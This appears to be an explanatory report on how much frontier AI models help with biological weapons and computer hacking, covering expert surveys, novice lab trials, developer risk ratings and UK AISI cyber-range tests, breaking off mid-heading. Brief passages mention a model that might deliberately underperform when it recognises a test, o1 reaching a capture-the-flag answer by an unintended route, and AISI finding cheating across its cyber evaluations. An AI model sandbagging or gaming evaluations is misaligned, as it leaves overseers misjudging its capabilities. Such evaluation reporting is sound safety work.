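Test scores don't measure how likely an epidemic is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked them to estimate the likelihood of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how their estimates would change if AI reached certain abilities.

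| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on sales of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 3% if the annual risk is a constant 0.3%, and about 14% if it is 1.5%. The safeguards in the last row would remove almost nine-tenths of the increase caused by AI, but one of them is a requirement that frontier models stay closed. AISI estimated that open-weight models were only four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025, so a rule that covers only frontier models might delay access to a given ability by less than a year.

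Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team on the VCT until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so in April 2025. This does not necessarily mean that the experts should now put the yearly risk at 1.5%. Those who thought the achievement was at least five years away may have imagined a far more capable AI than o3, and may decide on seeing o3 that the test was easier than it looked.

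A later survey supports this reading. Months after o3 had matched the virologists, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader range of disasters that included very costly outbreaks with fewer deaths. It fell to 0.2% after they learned that AI had helped novices in a laboratory trial less than most of the respondents had expected. The comparison with the first survey is rough because the panel was different. The respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter had initially put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference that is much larger than the fivefold effect the first panel had attributed to AI.

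## Trials of AI help in laboratory work

A written test cannot show whether a beginner could follow a model's advice in the laboratory. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 beginners and gave about half of them access to AI. The AI group completed the full job no more often than the other group. Later evidence suggests that this was both because the beginners lacked skills that no chatbot could give them and because the chatbots gave them bad advice.

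### The 2025 trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a harmless virus to imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They split the work into five tasks: measuring small volumes accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence. Participants, most of them undergraduates, received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff trained them in safety and gave them some general tips on using AI, but taught them nothing about the equipment.

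The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Of the 153 participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and, later, GPT-5, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

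Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Results on the separate tasks favoured AI a little. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 stages, they found that a larger share of the AI group had reached each stage but one. These results are far from independent, because someone who is ahead at one stage of a task will usually still be ahead at the next.

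AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used it more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the last, the AI users came to think less of the help they were getting, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the core sequence, so chance could easily have hidden a real effect or produced a false one. The AI group was 0.79 times as likely to finish as the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut a beginner's chances by about three-quarters or multiplied them by about two and a half. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

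The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted 12% and 27%, which was closer but still far too high. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is an 85.5% chance that AI helped. The trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

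The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a single task, and uplift can compound over a series of tasks. A 1.42-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would multiply to a 2.9-fold gain. The gains in the trial probably didn't multiply fully, because someone good at one task tends to be good at the others. In the pooled model, the estimated effect on the core sequence was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, so they never had to find a supplier. They did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, and they assembled DNA in a simplified exercise. But they worked only 20 hours a week for eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home, whereas a determined person could spend much longer.

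### The same generation of models on computer tasks

In the same month, a study by the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and others appeared to find the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems that they could solve at a computer. With AI, the novices were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as high.

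On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Expert virologists scored about 22%, but the comparison is rough because they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. Most of the written results come from ten people, who each answered many questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets of tasks, a long virology design problem. Novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because both groups had been given the key scientific paper. If so, much of the models' help on the other tasks was in finding the right information, and people who already have that information would benefit less.

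The two studies used several of the same models, so the difference between their results must come mainly from the tasks. An expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem and the relevant facts, but a beginner whose cell culture is dying has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough for a model to help, and then carry out the advice. The beginner has to do the same at the next step. Even with AI, the novices in the computer study got most of their answers wrong, and a single mistake can make a laboratory task fail.

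People also didn't get all the help the models could give. On a test of general molecular biology, models working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using them scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring helps when the model is right, but it would have hurt many people in the laboratory trial. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

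Zhang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge as well as expertise, because their participants did no laboratory work. Their results do support a narrower worry, that many more people can now get expert-level answers to written questions. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, although those were the safeguards of mid-2025.

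### Wrong advice or unpractised hands

The laboratory trial initially looked like good evidence that tacit knowledge was the obstacle, because it seemed that people knew what to do but could not do it. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to work out at a computer which of the supplied pieces to use. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials. The trial team recorded 56 of them as having asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task.

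*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, draws on the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Many people recorded as correct had requested several pieces, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a workable plan on their last attempt. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 had an unworkable plan and 17 had a workable plan that they could not carry out.

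Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate among all 60. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. The estimate also covers only one of the three core tasks.

The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the advice, and the 153 beginners never tried the improved answers.

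These findings make the trial much weaker evidence for a tacit-knowledge barrier. A person following a bad plan will fail however skilled they are, so the failures can't all be due to a lack of skill. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The exception was DNA assembly, as one would expect if bad advice had cancelled out any help the models gave.

A week earlier, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) had argued more broadly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society should not count on people lacking them. The trial gives their argument some support. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle. More than half of the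 internet group managed to grow cells within eight weeks, without a mentor or AI.

The case that tacit knowledge still matters is also strong, and rests partly on the same data. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan failed even though they had a well-stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts. Olvera points out that conditions in a secret laboratory would be much worse. Biological materials spoil, equipment drifts out of adjustment or breaks, and somebody hiding a weapons project can't easily call a technician. She cites military research that identifies access to equipment as one of the main limits on non-state groups.

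Much of a scientist's tacit knowledge is judgement rather than dexterity. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that the hard part is knowing why a delicate experiment failed and what to change in the next one. Models are still weak at this. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

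LabBench is a company's own preprint, each agent tried each task only once, and the criteria follow one laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the only sensible ones. It found that a one-sentence hint often brought out the right answer, so the models had the knowledge but failed to apply it. An experienced scientist could supply that hint but a beginner usually couldn't, which may be one reason AI helps trained people more than its test scores would suggest it helps novices.

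Tacit knowledge therefore remains a barrier, but it can change and it is not the only one. Better models will probably reduce the part that consists of judgement, but they can do much less about poor manual skill unless a machine does the handling.

### Robots in place of hands

*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes an experiment that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in early 2026. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper way to make a fluorescent protein without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 experiments over six months, the protein cost $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698.

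The project avoided the usual delay and expense of laboratory trial and error because each experiment was small, robots could run thousands of them, and every result was measured by one number, the cost per gram. This made it similar to the mathematics and programming tasks on which reasoning models improved so quickly. Few steps in a weapons project can be scored so easily, and there is certainly no such simple measure of whether a pathogen would spread among people.

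People also did much of the work. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that humans chose the scientific question and set the limits of the experiments, while GPT-5 worked out the details. The largest improvement came in the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and data analysis tools. But in that round they also improved the DNA template and the cell extract used in the reactions, so it is unclear how much of the gain was due to the model.

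The experiment shows that manual skill is not always necessary, provided somebody else has built, stocked and maintained an automated laboratory. Few beginners have one, and if they tried to rent time in a commercial laboratory, its staff could see what they ordered and refuse it. A well-funded group that owns its equipment and lacks only experienced scientists would be more worrying.

OpenAI has begun to test whether an AI agent can carry out a laboratory project by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an evaluation by Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes over several weeks' worth of work, with no human guidance after the start. The simulation assumed an advanced,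 well-resourced facility. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be concerning, and how much a success would show about real laboratory work depends on how faithfully the simulation reproduces the ways real experiments fail.

### What developers concluded in late 2026

By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated their best models as able to help people with limited training make known weapons. Neither thought its models had reached the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, a conclusion it held "with some uncertainty".

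The judgement about known weapons rests partly on trials of written plans. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Mythos Preview, people using that model to plan a virology procedure made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Opus 4.5 did better than its successor, so small differences in this trial are probably not meaningful. The fall to 4.3 may well be meaningful, but even one critical error can make a plan fail.

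Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.2, in November and again concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results of an exercise in which scientists had 16 hours to complete a difficult research design with the model's help. In 27 of 32 responses across two scenarios, participants called the task impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, graders thought the plans were unlikely to work, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

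Anthropic's report describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating how new a minor variation was. These failures are consistent with the LabBench results. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its mind.

Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

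OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17 and rated both High for biological and chemical weapons, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on those for Critical. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but is not certain, partly because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it.

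SecureBio's outside assessment, the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), also found no dramatic change, describing "mixed changes" compared with earlier models. Its most important finding was that, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version rarely refused to help evade the checks meant to stop dangerous orders of genetic material. OpenAI corrected this before release, and versions with the full safeguards refused every time.

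OpenAI also invited two leading pandemic scientists to look for ideas for new threats, using a version of Astra without safeguards. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways, according to the passage Turner quotes. They were told to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. OpenAI's Critical threshold mainly concerns help for experts, who would ask much better questions, so the exercise is only weak evidence that the model falls below it.

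On October 30, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved biology laboratories. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses fewer questions. The two have identical parameters, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), so comparing them gives some idea of how much refusals can lower a score. On one test of hazardous biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts refusals as correct answers, to estimate what a user might obtain if the refusals failed. Rosalind scored 85% by this method, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

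Trained people may be a more immediate concern than beginners. Scientists already have much of the practical skill that the beginners in the 2025 trial lacked, and they are better able to notice a wrong answer. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording doesn't establish whether the scientists intended to make a weapon or how much Claude helped them.

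### Chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each give chemical and biological weapons a joint rating, but the supporting evidence is uneven. Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview has about one page on chemical evaluations and about nine on biological ones. A CB-1 or High rating is therefore less informative about chemistry than about biology.

The laboratory trial tested beginners at keeping cells alive and assembling DNA. Making a chemical weapon requires neither, so their success rate is a poor guide to whether they could make one. Chemical and biological weapons do share some obstacles, including obtaining materials, working safely in secret and, as Aum Shinrikyo found, spreading the finished weapon.

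Nuclear and radiological weapons have no category of their own in these ratings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses only biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The lack of a nuclear or radiological rating does not show that models are harmless. OpenAI left nuclear weapons out partly because building them requires fissile material and classified knowledge. The need for fissile material is a real obstacle that better advice from a model would not remove. The need for classified knowledge would also make it hard for independent researchers to check any claim about how much a model helps.

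## Hacking tests, from puzzles to a hardened network

Hacking is much easier to test than weapon-making, so the record of AI hacking is longer and clearer than that in biology. In August 2024, the best language model solved fewer than a fifth of the professional hacking puzzles in one collection. By December 2026, two OpenAI models were reliably taking over a simulated company network that British experts had tried to secure.

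### Puzzles

In August 2024, a Stanford team published Cybench, an early attempt to put capture-the-flag tasks on a common scale. The team took 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions and rated each by how long the fastest human team had needed, from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving seven of the 40 (17.5%) without hints. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

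Scores rose quickly once developers had reasoning models. On OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Some of the gain may have come from specialisation, because GPT-5 is a general model and OpenAI built Codex-Max for long programming jobs. If so, training on programming also improves hacking. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports that OpenAI began planning for each new model as though it would reach the High level. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for hacking.

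The hardest level of AISI's own puzzles is meant for experts, and no model could complete a puzzle at that level before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well when AISI tested it that same month. Digital Today, a Korean news site, gives 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview on the hardest set. AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the 2.8 points between the two models, so neither model was clearly ahead.

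GPT-5.5 also solved one puzzle in 10 minutes 22 seconds that AISI thought would take a human expert about 12 hours. One puzzle is weak evidence, but it suggests that the time humans take, which Cybench used to measure difficulty, can be a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is for a model.

High scores can also mislead. Players often publish their solutions after a competition, so a model may have read the answer during training. A model can instead find the hidden string by an unintended route, as o1 did in 2024. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

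### Flaws in real software

Testing agents on undiscovered flaws in real software avoids the problem of memorised answers. In November 2024, Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program built into phones and web browsers. SQLite's developers had fixed it the day Google reported it to them, before it reached an official release. Google had narrowed the search by showing the agent recent changes to the code and asking it to look for problems similar to known ones. In August 2025, Google announced 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software. A human expert had checked each one before Google reported it to the developers.

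That same month DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to the contest Mayhem had won in 2016. The seven finalists' systems combined language models with older methods such as fuzzing. They searched 54 million lines of real open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. The 2016 contest had used software written for the event. The finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't known about. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

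The contest measured defence much more than attack. A system could prove it had found a flaw by supplying an input that triggered it, usually crashing the program, but turning a crash into control of a computer often takes far more work. Big Sleep's discoveries are limited as evidence about attackers for the same reason.

Claims about Mythos Preview in 2026 were much larger. Anthropic at first restricted the model to about 50 companies, and Logan Graham, who leads the company's security testing for the project, said those companies had found "many thousands" of flaws within a few weeks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* quotes him as saying that this was sometimes double what a partner would normally find in a year. He was counting flaws rated high or critical in severity, but those ratings were estimates, and Anthropic has an interest in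 the model looking powerful. Some critics dismissed the restricted release as publicity.

An outside test gives Anthropic's account some support. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, had ten experts examine the model. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. But it did worse without a running copy of the software than without the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. So an attacker who can't get a copy of the target would probably lose much of the model's help.

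XBOW also found that an agent based on GPT-5.5, given more time, often matched or beat Mythos Preview for less money. An attacker with a fixed budget might therefore do more damage with GPT-5.5, even though it is less accurate.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI had been moving away from puzzles since at least early 2025, when Ghanem described its plans for ranges with several operating systems, realistic networks and defensive tools. The Last Ones became the best known of these ranges. It is a 32-step corporate network that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In the spring 2026 tests, the leading models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI recorded how many steps each model completed as well as whether it finished, which showed progress even in models that never took over the network.

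| Model | Average steps out of 32 | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | At least 19 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | At least 9 | 3 of 10 | Never |

The two minimum figures count only the steps in completed attempts, so the true averages are almost certainly higher. The GPT-5.5 completions come from AISI's May update, as reported in Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

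Most of the first Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from the three attempts it finished. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three complete ones account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6.

The averages also allow a rough check on whether all the steps were equally hard. If they were, and if each attempt ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and it would have finished about one attempt in five. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps would imply 97.6% per step, and it would have finished nearly half. Both finished fewer attempts than that, which is consistent with the later steps being harder, although ten attempts are too few to be sure.

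They are also too few to show which version of Mythos Preview is better. If both had the same true success rate, a gap as large as three completions against six would appear more than a third of the time. Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, is better evidence that the newer version had improved, because no model had completed it before. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part, so its attempts did not test its skill with industrial equipment.

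AISI concluded from the first version's results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai give independent reasons for caution about the models of that spring in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. They built a public set of tests with 110 flaws in 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks containing 156 machines. GPT-5.5 did best of the six systems tested, but solved only 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks that began from a foothold inside a network. More concrete hints about where the weaknesses were raised its scores to 33.0% and 46.3%.

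Different test conditions help explain why these scores seem at odds with GPT-5.5's three complete takeovers of AISI's network. AISI had built a weak path into its network for models to find and allowed a very large token budget. Some of the Fudan networks had decoy machines and active defences. The agents there set off decoys, left warning signs and got inconsistent results when they repeated a task, though they also found previously unknown flaws in popular software.

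### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking, which covers autonomous attacks on well-protected systems. On September 1 it confirmed the rating, the first time it had placed any model at that level. It had given the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a High rating.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can build working attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All of them were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. OpenAI reported that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used far less text. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze,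 puts Astra's score on it at 39%. The score may have been lower because Astra had benefited from familiar material on the first test, or because the newer flaws were harder.

During that test, Astra also discovered two unreported V8 flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI then had specialists set the model to work on a browser and an operating system that were hardened, or configured to resist attack. In each case, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. These results are stronger evidence than the benchmark score because memorised answers cannot explain them.

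The rating is still open to doubt. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires attacks on "many" hardened systems without human intervention, but the published examples are one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also says experts led this part of the testing, but doesn't explain how much they helped.

OpenAI worked with the security company Irregular on a separate assessment. Irregular's main test uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw or prepared route. The model is given an objective that a computer can check. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports results from two other sets of tasks.

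| What Irregular tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long, multi-stage operations | 27% | 59% |
| Short network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks on finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular based the difficulty levels on predictions, which were not very good. GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium, although neither model solved any elite challenges. If experts can't tell in advance which targets will be difficult for a model, a company can't safely assume that its own systems are among them.

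Astra's improvement did not extend to evading detection. A model could become much better at breaking into machines and still be just as likely to set off an alarm, which would matter a great deal against a company that monitors its network.

Irregular confirmed that Astra could find new flaws in important products, including a widely used database system and an up-to-date mobile device. Astra also attacked a component of a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser and operating system. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's specialists may have given the model more help. The assessment is clearer evidence of a large increase in ability than it is for the Critical rating.

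### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range meant to stay difficult for some time. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The designers worked through the likely threats and tried to defend against them.

The Zero Energy network had separate sections for ordinary business, administration and research. Administrators had to use a dedicated computer for privileged work, internal traffic was signed or encrypted, and protective software ran on the machines. Most importantly, the designers planted no route for the attacker. Nobody had established that the network could be breached, unlike the one in The Last Ones, which its builders knew was vulnerable.

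AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, covers three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Each model began on a computer connected to the network, with no login details and no internet access. AISI told each model to gain administrative control of the research section, but not how to do it. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13.

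| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in AISI's equipment, unrelated to the test, cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, and its median run used 73.1 million tokens. It needed just over a third of the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did, though OpenAI released it less than three months later.

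AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said, "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI now worries that models may overtake new ranges before it finishes building them, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

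AISI was also struck that, when standard methods failed, the models formed hypotheses about how the defences worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its earlier ranges. That may be partly because those ranges had a planted path to follow, so models didn't need to do original research. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and failed every time, so the newer models do seem to have improved.

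Success in all 12 runs is consistent with a true success rate of about 78% or higher on this network. The runs don't provide an estimate for other networks, because they all attacked the same one. If the designers accidentally left one opening that suits the Astra models, all 12 runs could have exploited it. Tests on ten different hardened networks would be more informative than another hundred runs on Zero Energy.

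### How much the network resembled a real target

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists the test's limitations, most of which made the attack easier. The most serious was a network configuration error that let the models reach protected internal services from the start, when they should first have had to break into a machine that faced the outside world. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI calls this starting position "assumed compromise".

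The models still had no login details, so they had to get past most of the network's defences. But the perfect scores apply to an attacker who is already through the outer layer. A model that could get through that layer only half the time would have an overall success rate of about 50%. AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version.

The network also had no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and shut the attacker out, although it ran automatic protective software. Even the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took more than five hours, so a team that noticed the attack would have had time to intervene. Irregular's tests suggest that there would often have been signs of an attack to notice, though those tests used the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not evidence that a model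 could evade a capable security team.

AISI also had to leave a group of Windows protections off because they worked badly in the simulation, including one that isolates stored login secrets. The machines had no software updates from September onwards, so a flaw fixed that autumn could still have been open. Companies often run software that is a few months out of date, so the missing updates are a less serious departure from reality than the missing security team.

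The network was small and ran entirely on the company's premises, while most organisations now depend on cloud services to manage logins. It also had no real employees or accumulated old equipment. These differences did not necessarily make the attack easier. An attacker has more to search in a larger network and more ways to get lost, but forgotten machines and careless employees are also common ways in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

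Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC often encounters. He also warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. Both judgements are reasonable, since a model could do a lot of damage to weaker networks even if it couldn't break into the strongest ones.

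The results do not describe OpenAI's public products, which have safeguards. In one set of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get round its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds separate filters and monitoring, so the model's 8.5% failure rate is not that of the whole system. None of these safeguards would cover the open-weight models of similar ability that Haigh expects during 2027.

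AISI believes the test may also have understated what the models can do, because better scaffolding or a larger budget could have improved the results. This argument is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed but might have succeeded with more time, more computation or a different set-up. The two Astra models solved the range every time, so their success rate couldn't have improved, though they might have finished faster. For the same reason, the test can't show how much harder a network they could handle.

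AISI cited the models' unfamiliar behaviour as another reason to think they were more capable than its tests had shown. That is plausible but much less certain, because a new way of solving one network may not work on a harder one. AISI also did not test a person and a model working together. A skilled human could redirect an agent that was wasting hours on a dead end, and might know how to avoid alarms the agent would otherwise set off.

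## How fast hacking ability grows, and how far a trend can be extended

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. Results like these show that models improved, but not how fast. To find the rate of improvement, researchers estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. By this measure, hacking ability has doubled every few months since 2024. Estimates of the doubling time differ, and the newest models solve nearly all the tasks on which those estimates are based.

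### From timed experts to a curve

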